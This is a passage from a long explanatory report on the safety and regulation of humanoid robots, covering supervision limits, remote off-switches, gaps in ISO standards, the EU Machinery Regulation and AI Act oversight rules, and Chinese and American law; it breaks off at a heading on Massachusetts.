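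The practical limit is lower, because several robots can need help at once. If an average of 15 calls an hour arrive at random and each takes exactly two minutes, the supervisor is busy half the time and a call waits one minute on average. With 25 calls an hour, the average wait rises to five minutes. The night carer with six robots from the earlier example would spend 12 minutes an hour on them, if nothing else needed her attention.

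A robot can wait a few minutes for a supervisor if it can stand still without causing harm, for instance when it can't find a towel. But a supervisor who takes that long to respond can't prevent a fall, which is over in about a second. Supervisors can therefore resolve a robot's uncertainty or take the robot out of service, but its onboard sensors and software have to handle the fast dangers. This limits what legal requirements for supervision, such as the supervisory function in EU machinery law, can achieve.

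The calculation also assumes that robots need help independently of each other. If a bad software update makes all thirty call for help at the same time, the last one waits 58 minutes. The supervisor then needs a way to stop the whole group, which creates another danger.

### Remote off-switches

A supervisor in another building can stop a robot only over a network, so designers must decide what the robot does when the connection fails. Ding and colleagues set their G1 robot to halt. They tested this by breaking the link in four ways, such as disconnecting an antenna or switching off the wireless access point, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve trials are few, but the principle is sound for accidents, since a robot that loses contact stops instead of continuing unsupervised.

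If a robot stops whenever it loses its connection, anyone who can jam the radio signal can halt it. But if it keeps working without a connection, an attacker can disable the off-switch by jamming the signal. The better choice depends on the job. A robot holding a cube can stop at any moment, while one supporting a resident halfway out of bed may need to finish the movement.

An intruder who can send commands is more dangerous than one who can only block them. If a company has one off-switch for its whole fleet, an intruder who gains control of it could stop 10,000 robots at once. If the switch cuts the power, every robot that is walking could fall. The industrial protocol in the Siemens cell numbers its messages, checks their timing and adds a checksum. These measures catch lost or corrupted messages, but a checksum does not prove who sent a command.

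Several precautions would reduce the risk while keeping remote control. Remote commands could trigger only a balanced halt or a slow descent, while cutting the power would require a physical button on or near the robot. Stopping a whole fleet could require two people, and robots could reject any command without a valid cryptographic signature. The Siemens cell also requires a person to acknowledge each stop before work resumes.

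Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as collisions and falls, and fewer with cybersecurity. The two subjects overlap for humanoids, because an attacker who triggers the wrong kind of stop can make the robot fall.

### What the existing standards leave out

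Manufacturers normally use published standards to show that their robots are safe. Carole Franklin of the American automation trade body A3 told ZDNet Korea that these standards are voluntary, but that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part on industrial robots and another on installing them in a workplace. For typical high-risk safety functions, it requires a level of reliability equivalent to less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. It does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, according to a notice from the British manufacturing trade body MTA. The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, covers movement but excludes robots that actively balance.

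ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, so it is the standard that comes closest to covering a humanoid in a home or care home. Designers are meant to minimise the risk of overturning or falling, but the standard refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. Prather and Keller point out that such tests don't account for a machine that balances itself and changes its footing with every step. ISO is revising the 12-year-old standard. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the draft covers hazards, risk assessment and scenarios of use but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a Korean technology policy researcher cited in the article, considers this a serious omission.

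ISO/TS 15066, the source of the chest limits above, does not help much either. It covers arms mounted on the floor, on a track or on a statically stable base, which stay where they are when they stop. Its limits are also meant only for people working with the robot, not for passers-by. Prather and Keller found only one safety standard that does not exclude legged robots, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, and it covers tipping only when a load is too heavy or too far from the base.

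Prather and Keller also question these standards' use of failures per hour to measure reliability. That measure suits a switch, which either works or is broken, but a humanoid can fall with every part working because someone bumped into it or the floor was wet. They recommend borrowing from the car industry, which has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but cannot cope with a situation.

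### Testing balance

The IEEE group's answer is to measure balance directly. It proposes six example tests for a robot that picks up, carries and puts down loads:

- standing still on flat, sloping and uneven surfaces while testers push and pull the robot
- walking over different terrain and around obstacles
- carrying loads of various weights and shapes
- handling objects without losing balance
- recovering from a deliberate push or fall
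- handing objects to a person or guiding one by touch

Testers would record things like the strongest push the robot withstands, how far it sways, how often it falls and how hard it lands. Regulators or customers could then choose pass marks for each setting. A robot for public places might have to withstand harder pushes than one that works among trained staff, but its hands might not need to be as precise.

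The group acknowledges that nobody can test every combination of task, floor and disturbance, and that good test results may not hold in real work, so it also wants a measure of stability that the robot can compute as it moves. Existing measures mostly describe the present moment, for example whether the robot could still avoid a fall by taking one more step. A safety guarantee would require a measure that predicts stability throughout the planned movement. The stop-prediction networks described above are an early attempt at this, though Ding and colleagues caution that predictions learned from data do not by themselves provide the evidence that certification requires.

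There has been some progress since the group reported in September 2025. The Russian technology site iXBT's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reports a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. It appears to be ISO 18646-5, which Prather and Keller described as a nearly finished draft. Buyers can use a test standard to judge how well a robot walks, but it doesn't specify how well the robot must walk to be safe near people.

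### A safety standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard to fill that gap for factories. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that actively balance, however many arms, legs or wheels they have. It will therefore cover four-legged robots and balancing wheeled ones as well as humanoids. A second part will deal with installing them in a workplace.

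ISO approved the project in May 2025. By early 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, according to ZDNet Korea, and Franklin expected publication around May 2028. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, and ISO was consulting the committee's members on it. No later stage appears to have been announced by early October. Novanta, a supplier that sits on the working group, lists the remaining steps in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* as agreement within the committee, a wider round of comments and voting, and final approval. Mint's report of July 2026 still gives mid-2028 as the target. At the current rate of production, many humanoids will be in use before the standard is published.

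The standard will apply only in workplaces that keep the public out or restrict its access. It would not cover the shows in Xiangyang and Urumqi where humanoids kicked children, because they took place in front of the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, and robots that people ride, such as the GD01, or wear, such as exoskeletons.

Care homes are outside its scope too. ISO is also drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots, but it excludes machines that lift or transport people. A humanoid that lifts residents out of bed would therefore be covered mainly by the revised ISO 13482, whose current draft contains no force limits and no test for whether the robot can stop without dropping someone.

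## What must a maker show before selling one in Europe?

Safety standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer must obey the law wherever it sells. The European Union appears to have no law specifically for humanoids. It regulates them as machinery, along with forklifts and circular saws. From 20 January 2027, the main law will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive.

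A maker must design the machine to meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, compile a technical file showing how it meets them, and sign a declaration that makes the maker responsible for compliance. It can then attach the CE mark and sell the machine throughout the EU, without a government licence for each model. The check that comes before the declaration is called a conformity assessment. For most machines, the maker does this itself, but for some, an independent testing organisation, known as a notified body, must take part.

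If a Chinese maker wants to sell a two-legged humanoid that will carry boxes in a Rotterdam warehouse, the importer must make sure that the maker has done the assessment, and must keep a copy of the declaration for at least ten years.

### Which robots count as machinery

The Rotterdam robot fits the legal definition of machinery, which is roughly a set of parts, at least one of them moving, joined together for a specific application and fitted with a drive system. A humanoid sold for many jobs fits the words "specific application" less clearly. However, the definition includes a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application, so a company could not avoid the rules just by selling the robot without that software.

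Some humanoids fall outside the regulation. It excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and those designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes equipment specific to amusement parks, but a general-purpose humanoid is unlikely to qualify just because a park bought it.

The regulation may not cover some home robots. It excludes household appliances that already come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, and the European Union gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi. The regulation doesn't define a household appliance, so a maker could argue that a humanoid with Wi-Fi that folds laundry at home is one. If that argument succeeded, the machinery rules on supervision and learning would not apply to a machine that works among children. A robot that lifts patients might also count as a medical device, which is covered by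 a separate law.

A maker can show a non-compliant humanoid at a trade fair if it posts a visible sign saying so and takes adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union justifies this by saying that such displays present no safety risk. That claim is hard to accept after the injuries at robot shows in China.

### Drivers and supervisors

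The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode in which all its essential safety functions work, throughout the area where it travels and works, without permanent interaction by an operator. The Rotterdam robot would qualify if, for example, it could detect and avoid people unaided. A robot that plans its own route but relies on someone to watch for collisions would not qualify.

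The supervisor is the person responsible for watching such a machine. "Where relevant", the machine must have a supervisory function, a remote link through which the supervisor receives information and alerts and gives commands. Section 3.2.4 of the safety requirements in Annex III limits these commands to stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing in its working area. The machine must also alert the supervisor when a present or impending danger requires them to step in.

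The machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. This settles one design question about remote off-switches, because a robot that needs this function must stop working if it loses its supervisor. A lost connection also must not create a hazardous situation or make the machine drop what it is holding. The Rotterdam robot might meet both rules by halting while still holding its box, but a robot halfway through lifting a person would have to reach a safe position by itself.

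Section 3.2.4 also allows remote commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. This condition is sensible for starting a robot, but read literally it also applies to stopping one, so a supervisor whose camera failed would lose the remote stop too. A maker could avoid this by making the robot halt whenever the picture is lost.

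The regulation sets no limit on how many robots one person may supervise, leaving the number to the maker and the employer. The requirement for a complete and accurate view should discourage a company from making one person watch thirty screens.

Different rules apply when a person moves the robot from a distance, because the law treats that person as a driver. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if a signal confirming the connection doesn't arrive in time. A humanoid that carries boxes alone under a supervisor may therefore switch to the rules for driven machines when someone remotely takes over its arms to free a tangled strap.

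### Limits on machines that learn

The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term. This makes it unclear whether the rules cover most neural networks, which learn during training and then stay fixed until the maker issues an update.

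On a narrow reading, the term covers only robots that keep learning at work, because a fixed network does not evolve. On a wide reading, it covers any behaviour that comes from machine learning. The preamble gives some support to both. It describes machines that can learn to perform new actions, which favours the narrow reading. But it justifies stricter checks by citing these systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. The first two reasons favour the wide reading, because a fixed network is just as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that is still learning.

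The preamble also excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A fixed network can no longer learn, but nobody wrote its rules by hand, so it meets only half of that description. The wide reading seems closer to the purpose of the law, and Intertek warns that the term covers more than many engineers would assume. Until a court or official guidance settles the matter, a cautious maker would treat a trained network as self-evolving.

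Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains the main duties for control systems. They must withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to create a hazard, and a fault in their hardware or logic must not create one. The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be hazardous, even while the machine is learning.

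Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must meet three further requirements. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". They must be able to record data about safety-related decisions. It must also be possible to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe.

The limit on tasks fits badly with a general-purpose humanoid. A maker that defined the task broadly, such as handling any object in a warehouse, would have to assess the hazards of handling every such object, including boxes that are heavy, sharp or full of acid. The risk assessment must also cover hazards the maker can foresee from the machine's intended evolution after sale.

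Updates raise a similar problem. The regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker did not plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that calls for significant new protection. An update that sends new skills to the whole fleet isn't a substantial modification if the maker planned such updates from the start. The maker should have covered those skills in the original risk assessment, but may have written it before anyone knew what they would be. If the warehouse trained the robot to do something its maker never foresaw, and this required new protection, the warehouse would have to carry out the new assessment itself.

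Annex III also requires makers, where relevant, to adapt such machines to respond appropriately to people and to tell operators what they are going to do and why. A robot can easily announce that it is about to lift a box, but explaining why is harder if a neural network turns camera images directly into movement, because even the network's designers may not know the reason.

### What the maker must keep on record

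The maker must keep the technical file and the declaration for at least ten years after it puts the machine on the market. If a national authority gives reasons for needing the source code or programming logic to check compliance, the maker must provide it.

The law also requires the robot to log interventions in its software and each version of its safety software. This log must be available for five years after each upload. Data on how a software-based safety system made its decisions must remain available for one year after collection. If the Rotterdam robot failed to stop for a worker, investigators could use these records to find out which software was running and whether the robot had detected him.

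However, the injured worker could not demand the log or the decision data under these provisions, which reserve both for showing a national authority that the machine complies. He would have to seek evidence through liability law. A year is also a short time to keep the data when the cause of an injury is disputed later, although the provision does not stop a maker from keeping it longer.

### When an outside body must assess the robot

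Annex I lists the machines that need stricter assessment. For those in Part A, a notified body must always take part. It can examine a sample of the model, approve and monitor the maker's quality system, or check each machine. For those in Part B, which include chainsaws and some presses, the maker doesn't need a notified body if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has officially recognised as a way to show compliance. Makers of machines in neither part assess their own products.

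Neither part lists humanoids, so the maker of a 90 kg walking robot may not need an outside assessment, although a chainsaw maker who departs from the standards does. The software in a humanoid's safety system can bring it under Part A, which includes safety components, and systems built into machines, that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure safety functions. When such a system is built into a machine, the outside assessment is obligatory "in respect only of those systems", so the notified body doesn't have to examine the whole robot.

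A large neural network could control the Rotterdam robot's every movement while an ordinary laser scanner detects people and hand-written code triggers the stop. The maker can then do its own assessment, however unpredictable the robot's movements are, because the network doesn't perform a safety function. If a trained camera system detects people instead, that system needs outside assessment, at least on the wide reading of self-evolving behaviour.

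The balance controller is the hardest case. The law defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A balanced emergency stop depends on the controller, so if the controller is a trained network, like the one that stops the G1, there is a strong argument that it performs a safety function. A maker might reply that the network merely makes the robot walk. The text of the regulation doesn't settle the question, which could decide whether most two-legged robots need outside assessment.

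The Commission could remove the doubt by adding humanoids to Part A, which it can do without a new law. A category qualifies if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess new technology. Humanoids seem to meet both of those. But the Commission must also consider accident data for at least the previous four years, and hardly any exists for humanoids. Without a public register of injuries, it is therefore harder to justify stricter checks before sale.

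### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Some may be built into the system, and others may be steps for the organisation that uses it to take.

Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be aware that people tend to trust automated output too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. All of these requirements apply as "appropriate and proportionate".

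Article 14 requires more than the supervisory function in machinery law, which lets a supervisor receive alerts and stop, start or park the robot. Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system must also understand it well enough to know when to distrust it. A warehouse supervisor, for example, might need to know that the robot often fails to recognise people who are crouching.

Article 14's reference to a safe state suits a robot that may fall without power, but its stop button applies to the AI system, which may be only one part of the robot. If the high-risk system is the camera software that detects people, switching it off while the robot keeps walking would make the robot more dangerous, so the stop has to halt the machine too.

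An AI system built into a product is high-risk under the Act only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law requires a third party to assess that product. For humanoids, this requirement depends on whether their behaviour counts as self-evolving, which is uncertain. A robot that its maker can assess alone would not come under Article 14 as machinery.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

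The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI apply directly to products whose governing law is listed in Section A of its Annex I. Almost none of those duties apply directly to products whose law is listed in Section B, and lawmakers must instead write similar requirements into that law. Machinery was originally in Section A.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to Section B. Article 14 therefore no longer applies directly to an AI system that is high-risk only because of its role in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it makes under powers granted by Parliament and the member states. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

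The delegated act has to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also reflect the duties to run a quality management system, keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. The stop button requirement should therefore reappear in some form. The European Union requires a "consistent" level of protection, which leaves the Commission some freedom over the wording.

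The omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, an AI system that serves only purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance does not have a safety function. A maker might describe the network that moves its robot's arms in those terms, but the network would still meet the second part of the definition if its failure could make the robot hit somebody.

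### Less paperwork or less protection?

Manufacturers' main argument for the change is that it avoids double assessment. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, describes the problem. If a machine contained an AI device that affects safety, such as a collision-avoidance system, its maker could have faced one assessment of the device under the AI Act and another of the complete machine under machinery law. With machinery in Section B, a single assessment should in principle be enough.

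The argument has some merit. The two laws define safety components differently, and a notified body competent to test machines might not have had approval to test AI. Official standards for the AI Act were also late. But the duplication was smaller than it sounds, because the AI Act already let makers combine the two assessments and add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management. Clearer guidance and more qualified testing bodies might have solved much of the problem without moving machinery.

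Critics see a gap in protection because lawmakers have taken the duties out of the AI Act but have not yet written them into the other law. This worries trade unions in particular, since warehouse and factory workers will be closest to the robots. Parliament or the member states can block a delegated act, and if they did, or if the Commission missed the deadline, the AI Act's duties would not automatically return. EUROGIP notes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations, not abolish them, but that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

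The timing is a weaker objection to the move, because the omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products that stay in Section A, from August 2027 to August 2028. A humanoid maker would have had until then even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

A more lasting gap concerns the organisations that use the robots. Article 26 of the AI Act requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it is not among the articles that the delegated act must reflect. The maker of the Rotterdam robot may therefore have to build in good controls, while the warehouse has no duty under this body of law to employ someone who can use them. Workplace safety law fills part of the gap by requiring employers to provide safe equipment and train staff, but it offers less protection to visitors or to a family with a robot at home.

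The change also narrows what the rules protect. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, while the delegated act will add health and safety requirements. If a humanoid films everyone it passes, data protection law will mainly govern the privacy questions. If it also ranks workers by performance, that function could still be high-risk under a separate list in the AI Act. The duties for systems on that list are due to apply from 2 December 2027.

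### What applies in the meantime

| From | Main rules for a humanoid that counts as machinery |
|---|---|
| Now | The Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same regulation, with added requirements for high-risk AI |

The rules that apply to a robot depend on when that individual unit first goes on the EU market, not when the maker launched the model. A shop can still sell a unit that complied with the old directive and reached the market before 20 January 2027, but a unit of the same model that reaches the market on or after that date must meet the new rules.

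Between January 2027 and August 2028, a maker will have to meet all the existing requirements on supervision, learning and record-keeping, but not the additional duties on AI. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, the maker may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show compliance, once these are available. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that machinery law had no AI standards yet.

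Standards are also late for machinery in general. In April 2026, according to draft minutes of the Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026), the first decision recognising harmonised standards under the new regulation was still to come. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, said the Commission's guide to the regulation consisted of draft chapters that could still change. A humanoid maker can comply without a recognised standard, but must then explain in its technical file why its own solution is safe.

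### Hackers and home users

The Machinery Regulation covers cyberattacks only where they affect safety. Makers must protect safety-critical software from corruption, and the robot must keep evidence of changes to it. A remote-controlled machine must respond only to signals from its intended control units, so checking messages for errors without verifying the sender would probably not be enough.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital parts. On the timetable adopted in 2024, makers had to start reporting actively exploited weaknesses in September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, when the main duties apply, makers will have to design products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. If a maker stops issuing updates after a few years, strong machines could remain in people's homes with known flaws.

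The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers risks to consumers that more specific EU laws do not. It requires consumer products to be safe and requires makers to consider cybersecurity and any ability of the product to learn. It would provide some protection if a home humanoid fell outside the machinery rules, but it requires nothing as specific as a supervisory function or a limit on the robot's task.

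### Does the law guarantee that someone can stop it?

Parts of the European Union's machinery law come close to guaranteeing that people can stop a machine. Machines must have a control that brings them safely to a complete halt, and stop commands take priority over start commands. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode.

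A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, either because it would not stop the machine sooner or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. The law also allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements. If a two-legged robot can kneel or sit down before it stops, its maker would therefore have a poor argument for leaving out the stop button on the grounds that it would make the robot fall.

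The general rules on stopping, including those on emergency stops, also do not apply to a mobile machine's "travelling function". Instead, the machine must be able to slow down, stop and stay still safely under all the conditions its maker allows for, and a driver must be able to stop it. An autonomous machine must work in an enclosed area with protection around it, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both. Separating travel from other functions makes sense for a vehicle with wheels and brakes, but is difficult for a robot that uses its whole body to balance. Its arms may come under one set of rules and its walking under another. When it walks autonomously it has no driver, and the rules require a remote stop for its supervisor only "where relevant".

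The law makes similar allowances for balance. Machines must be stable enough not to fall, and a power failure must not create a hazard. A two-legged robot that collapses when its battery fails does not meet those aims. Under Annex III, however, if current technology does not allow a maker to meet every objective, the maker must come as close as it can.

EU law therefore requires a stop in most circumstances, but the main test is whether the maker has reduced the risks as far as current technology allows. That may be the better test for a machine that has to balance, since an absolute right to cut the power would sometimes injure the person who used it. But it gives the maker a great deal of discretion. If the Rotterdam robot has a conventional safety system, nobody outside the company has to check the maker's decision about what the stop button should do before the robot is sold.

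## What do China, the United States and other countries regulate?

In other countries, as in the European Union, most of the binding law that applies to humanoids predates them. China is writing rules specifically for humanoids, but the most ambitious are still plans. American lawmakers have proposed bills on armed robots and on Chinese robots. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom rely mainly on general safety law, which contains some of the clearest provisions on stopping a machine.

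### China's guidelines and standards

Chinese law bans making, selling or importing products that fail a mandatory national standard. Companies can choose whether to follow recommended standards, which have GB/T in their numbers. Guidelines are weaker still, so a Chinese rule on humanoids can be anything from a condition of sale to a statement of aims.

The Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines of July 2024 are voluntary, and no authority can punish a company for ignoring them. Several Shanghai organisations, including the city's law society and its AI industry association, issued them at a conference. Under the guidelines, makers should protect human safety and dignity, set up systems for risk warnings and emergencies, and teach users to handle the robots lawfully. According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), the organisers published the document for open signature.

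On 28 February 2026, a technical committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released the national standards framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users worked on it, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). The framework has six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

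The framework is a plan for standards that the committee and its partners would then write, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. It therefore places no duty on makers by itself. In August the ministry published a draft guide that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, and Xinhua reported that comments were open until 23 September. The advisory speed limit of 0.5 m/s near people, due to take effect in April 2027, is an early example of a specific safety recommendation.

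Much of this work is about industrial efficiency. ECNS's *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (2026) describes companies that duplicate each other's work because they label and store their data differently. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder and a vice-chair of the committee, wants common definitions of tasks, evaluation systems and safety standards first. A standard for swapping hands between robots may be useful, but it does not make bystanders safer.

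### Research guidelines with a duty to keep robots stoppable

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* reports that the guidelines define an intelligent robot as one that can perceive, decide and carry out tasks by itself in an unstructured or changing environment. This definition covers humanoids without having to define a human shape.

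According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, developers must keep intelligent robots under effective human supervision and authorisation at all times. People must be able to stop the robots, take over control, and pause, adjust or terminate what they are doing. If a robot keeps learning, its developers must also define which decisions it can make itself and which belong to its supervisor, and specify when a person must confirm an action.

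According to ITHome, developers must also reassess the risks after a major technical update, a new function or an increase in autonomy, and repeat the ethics review if necessary. This looks stricter than the EU's test, under which an update may not count as a substantial modification if the maker planned it from the start.

The duty of constant supervision is harder to interpret. It could require a separate person to watch each robot, which would eliminate most of the savings that companies expect from autonomy, or it could let one person watch thirty screens, which would offer little protection against a fall. Neither account mentions a limit on the number of robots per supervisor, or what a two-legged robot should do when somebody terminates its task.

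The broadcaster N1 points out in *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) that the guidelines are not a mandatory product standard, despite the word "must". They may still influence what gets built. Xinmin Weekly notes that ten Chinese government bodies issued trial measures on ethics review in 2023. These measures require additional expert review for some highly autonomous systems that could endanger people, and a review committee could refuse a project that ignored the new guidelines. But the guidelines address developers, so they would not directly bind a park manager who rents a finished robot and lets it perform next to children.

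### A plan for a mandatory ethics standard

On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced a consultation on ethical design requirements for humanoids. Reports differ on how far the work has got. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) calls the proposals "draft standards". Xinhua's Chinese report says the ministry is seeking views on a plan to write a mandatory national standard. N1 also reports that officials are asking whether to start drafting, and that there is no final legal text to comment on.

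The notice set a one-week comment period, from 3 to 9 December. The standard is one of nine in a package, and ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that writing it is scheduled to take 18 months. Even if the ministry approved the plan immediately, the text would not be due until about June 2028, so no maker has to comply with it now.

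According to Xinhua's wording, the plan would require a humanoid to indicate continuously that it is a robot while it is switched on. Eastern Eye instead describes an announcement at each start-up with periodic reminders, and ABC Color mentions only the start-up. The difference matters in a hospital, where a patient may first meet a robot hours after a nurse has turned it on. The plan doesn't specify whether a light, a badge or a spoken message would be enough.

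Users would have to actively confirm intimate physical contact beforehand. This seems straightforward for a companion robot but less so for a care robot. Washing a resident is intimate in the ordinary sense, and a resident with advanced dementia may be unable to confirm it. The drafters would have to decide whether a relative or carer could consent on the resident's behalf, and whether the robot must ask again each morning.

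The standard would also restrict "excessive" emotional companionship, forbid designs that encourage emotional dependence, and let users leave the robot's emotional mode with one touch. This last requirement is not an emergency stop, though TechRadar's *China proposes limits on 'excessive emotional companionship' for robots* jokes about using it to terminate a troublesome robot. A humanoid could leave its emotional mode and go on walking, carrying a tray or performing a kick.

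Robots would need informed consent before collecting data. They would also need automatic safeguards in private settings and encrypted storage for biometric data such as face scans. Scrapping a robot would require irreversibly erasing all the data on it, and ABC Color adds that users could request deletion sooner. Other standards in the package deal with physical hazards. Together they cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, data protection, record-keeping and management of the machines. One of them may eventually require a way to stop the whole robot, but they are at the same early stage.

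Manufacturers will help write the ethics standard. N1 lists UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot among the main drafters, alongside Peking University and a state electronics standards institute. The manufacturers know the machines well, but they also have a commercial interest in the rules. A limit on emotional companionship, for example, would directly affect what UBTech can sell. In June the company launched lifelike, silicone-skinned companions that can imitate and recognise more than 20 emotional expressions and states. Premium versions cost about $137,000, according to Eastern Eye.

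China has binding rules on AI services that imitate people. Since July 2026, they have barred minors from virtual romantic relationships through companion apps, according to Eastern Eye. Because the rules apply to the service, they may also cover the same chatbot inside a robot. If so, Chinese regulation would have fewer gaps for emotional harm than for physical harm, even though the publicly reported injuries from humanoids in China have come from kicks and collisions.

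### An identity code for every robot

The proposed ethics standard would also require each humanoid to carry a unique code that nobody can alter. Draft measures that the industry ministry published on 6 November 2026 may introduce such codes sooner and for all types of robot. Manufacturers would give each unit a code identifying its maker, product and serial number. ITHome reports that the comment period ran until 5 December.

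The draft measures also show how a voluntary standard can become compulsory. GB/T 48541-2026, a recommended standard that was itself still open for comment in November, sets out the format of the code. As ITHome explains, once an official rule refers to a recommended standard, companies covered by the rule have to follow that standard in practice.

A national platform for humanoids had already issued about 28,000 identity codes by May, using a different 29-digit format. The codes are meant to follow each machine from the factory to the scrapyard. Gao Jiyang, founder of the robot company Galaxea, told ECNS that small mechanical differences between units can grow when a large AI model controls them. This makes each robot's individual history important. The codes don't let anyone steer or stop a robot, but they should help investigators find out which unit was involved in an accident and who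 made it.

### Federal law in the United States

No American federal statute deals specifically with the safety of humanoids. The main workplace regulator is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It has no specific standard for robots, but employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can inspect a warehouse and fine an employer, and some states run equivalent agencies.

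Older OSHA rules on machinery also apply. Employers must guard dangerous moving parts. Before servicing a machine, workers must isolate it from its power and release or restrain any energy still stored in it. For a two-legged robot, that should include the energy of its raised weight, so a technician would need to lay it down or hang it from a frame before disconnecting the battery. OSHA has no general rule requiring an emergency stop on every workplace robot, although the general duty may lead an employer to install one.

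In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates humanoids sold for home use. It does not approve ordinary products before sale, so a company can sell a humanoid before any federal body has checked how it falls. Companies must tell the commission within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and it can seek a recall or ban a product. It can also set mandatory standards, but only if a voluntary standard would not reduce the risk enough or companies would not widely follow it.

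In the United States, the rules for a humanoid can depend on its intended use. If a maker sold one for lifting patients, the Food and Drug Administration would probably treat it as a medical device and might have to clear it before it could be sold. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about what a home robot records. A robot show for a paying audience falls mainly under state and local law, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects the show's workers but not its audience.

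### The American Security Robotics Act

The best-known federal bill on humanoids, the American Security Robotics Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from companies linked to China and certain other countries. A private warehouse or family could still buy a Chinese robot. The bill was introduced in March 2026 and does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December. It will lapse if Congress doesn't enact it before the current term ends in January.

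The security argument for it is reasonable. A humanoid carries cameras and microphones, moves around inside buildings, and takes software updates from its maker. But the country of origin is a crude measure of this risk, since a badly secured American robot could also let an intruder in. Testing how the robot authenticates commands would address the danger more directly, though it would not help if the maker itself were the threat.

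The bill would not regulate balance, force or emergency stops, so an American robot that met its conditions could be as heavy and as likely to fall as the Chinese one it replaced. China also controls trade in these machines, requiring export licences for certain legged robots.

### Massachusetts and the ban on armed robots

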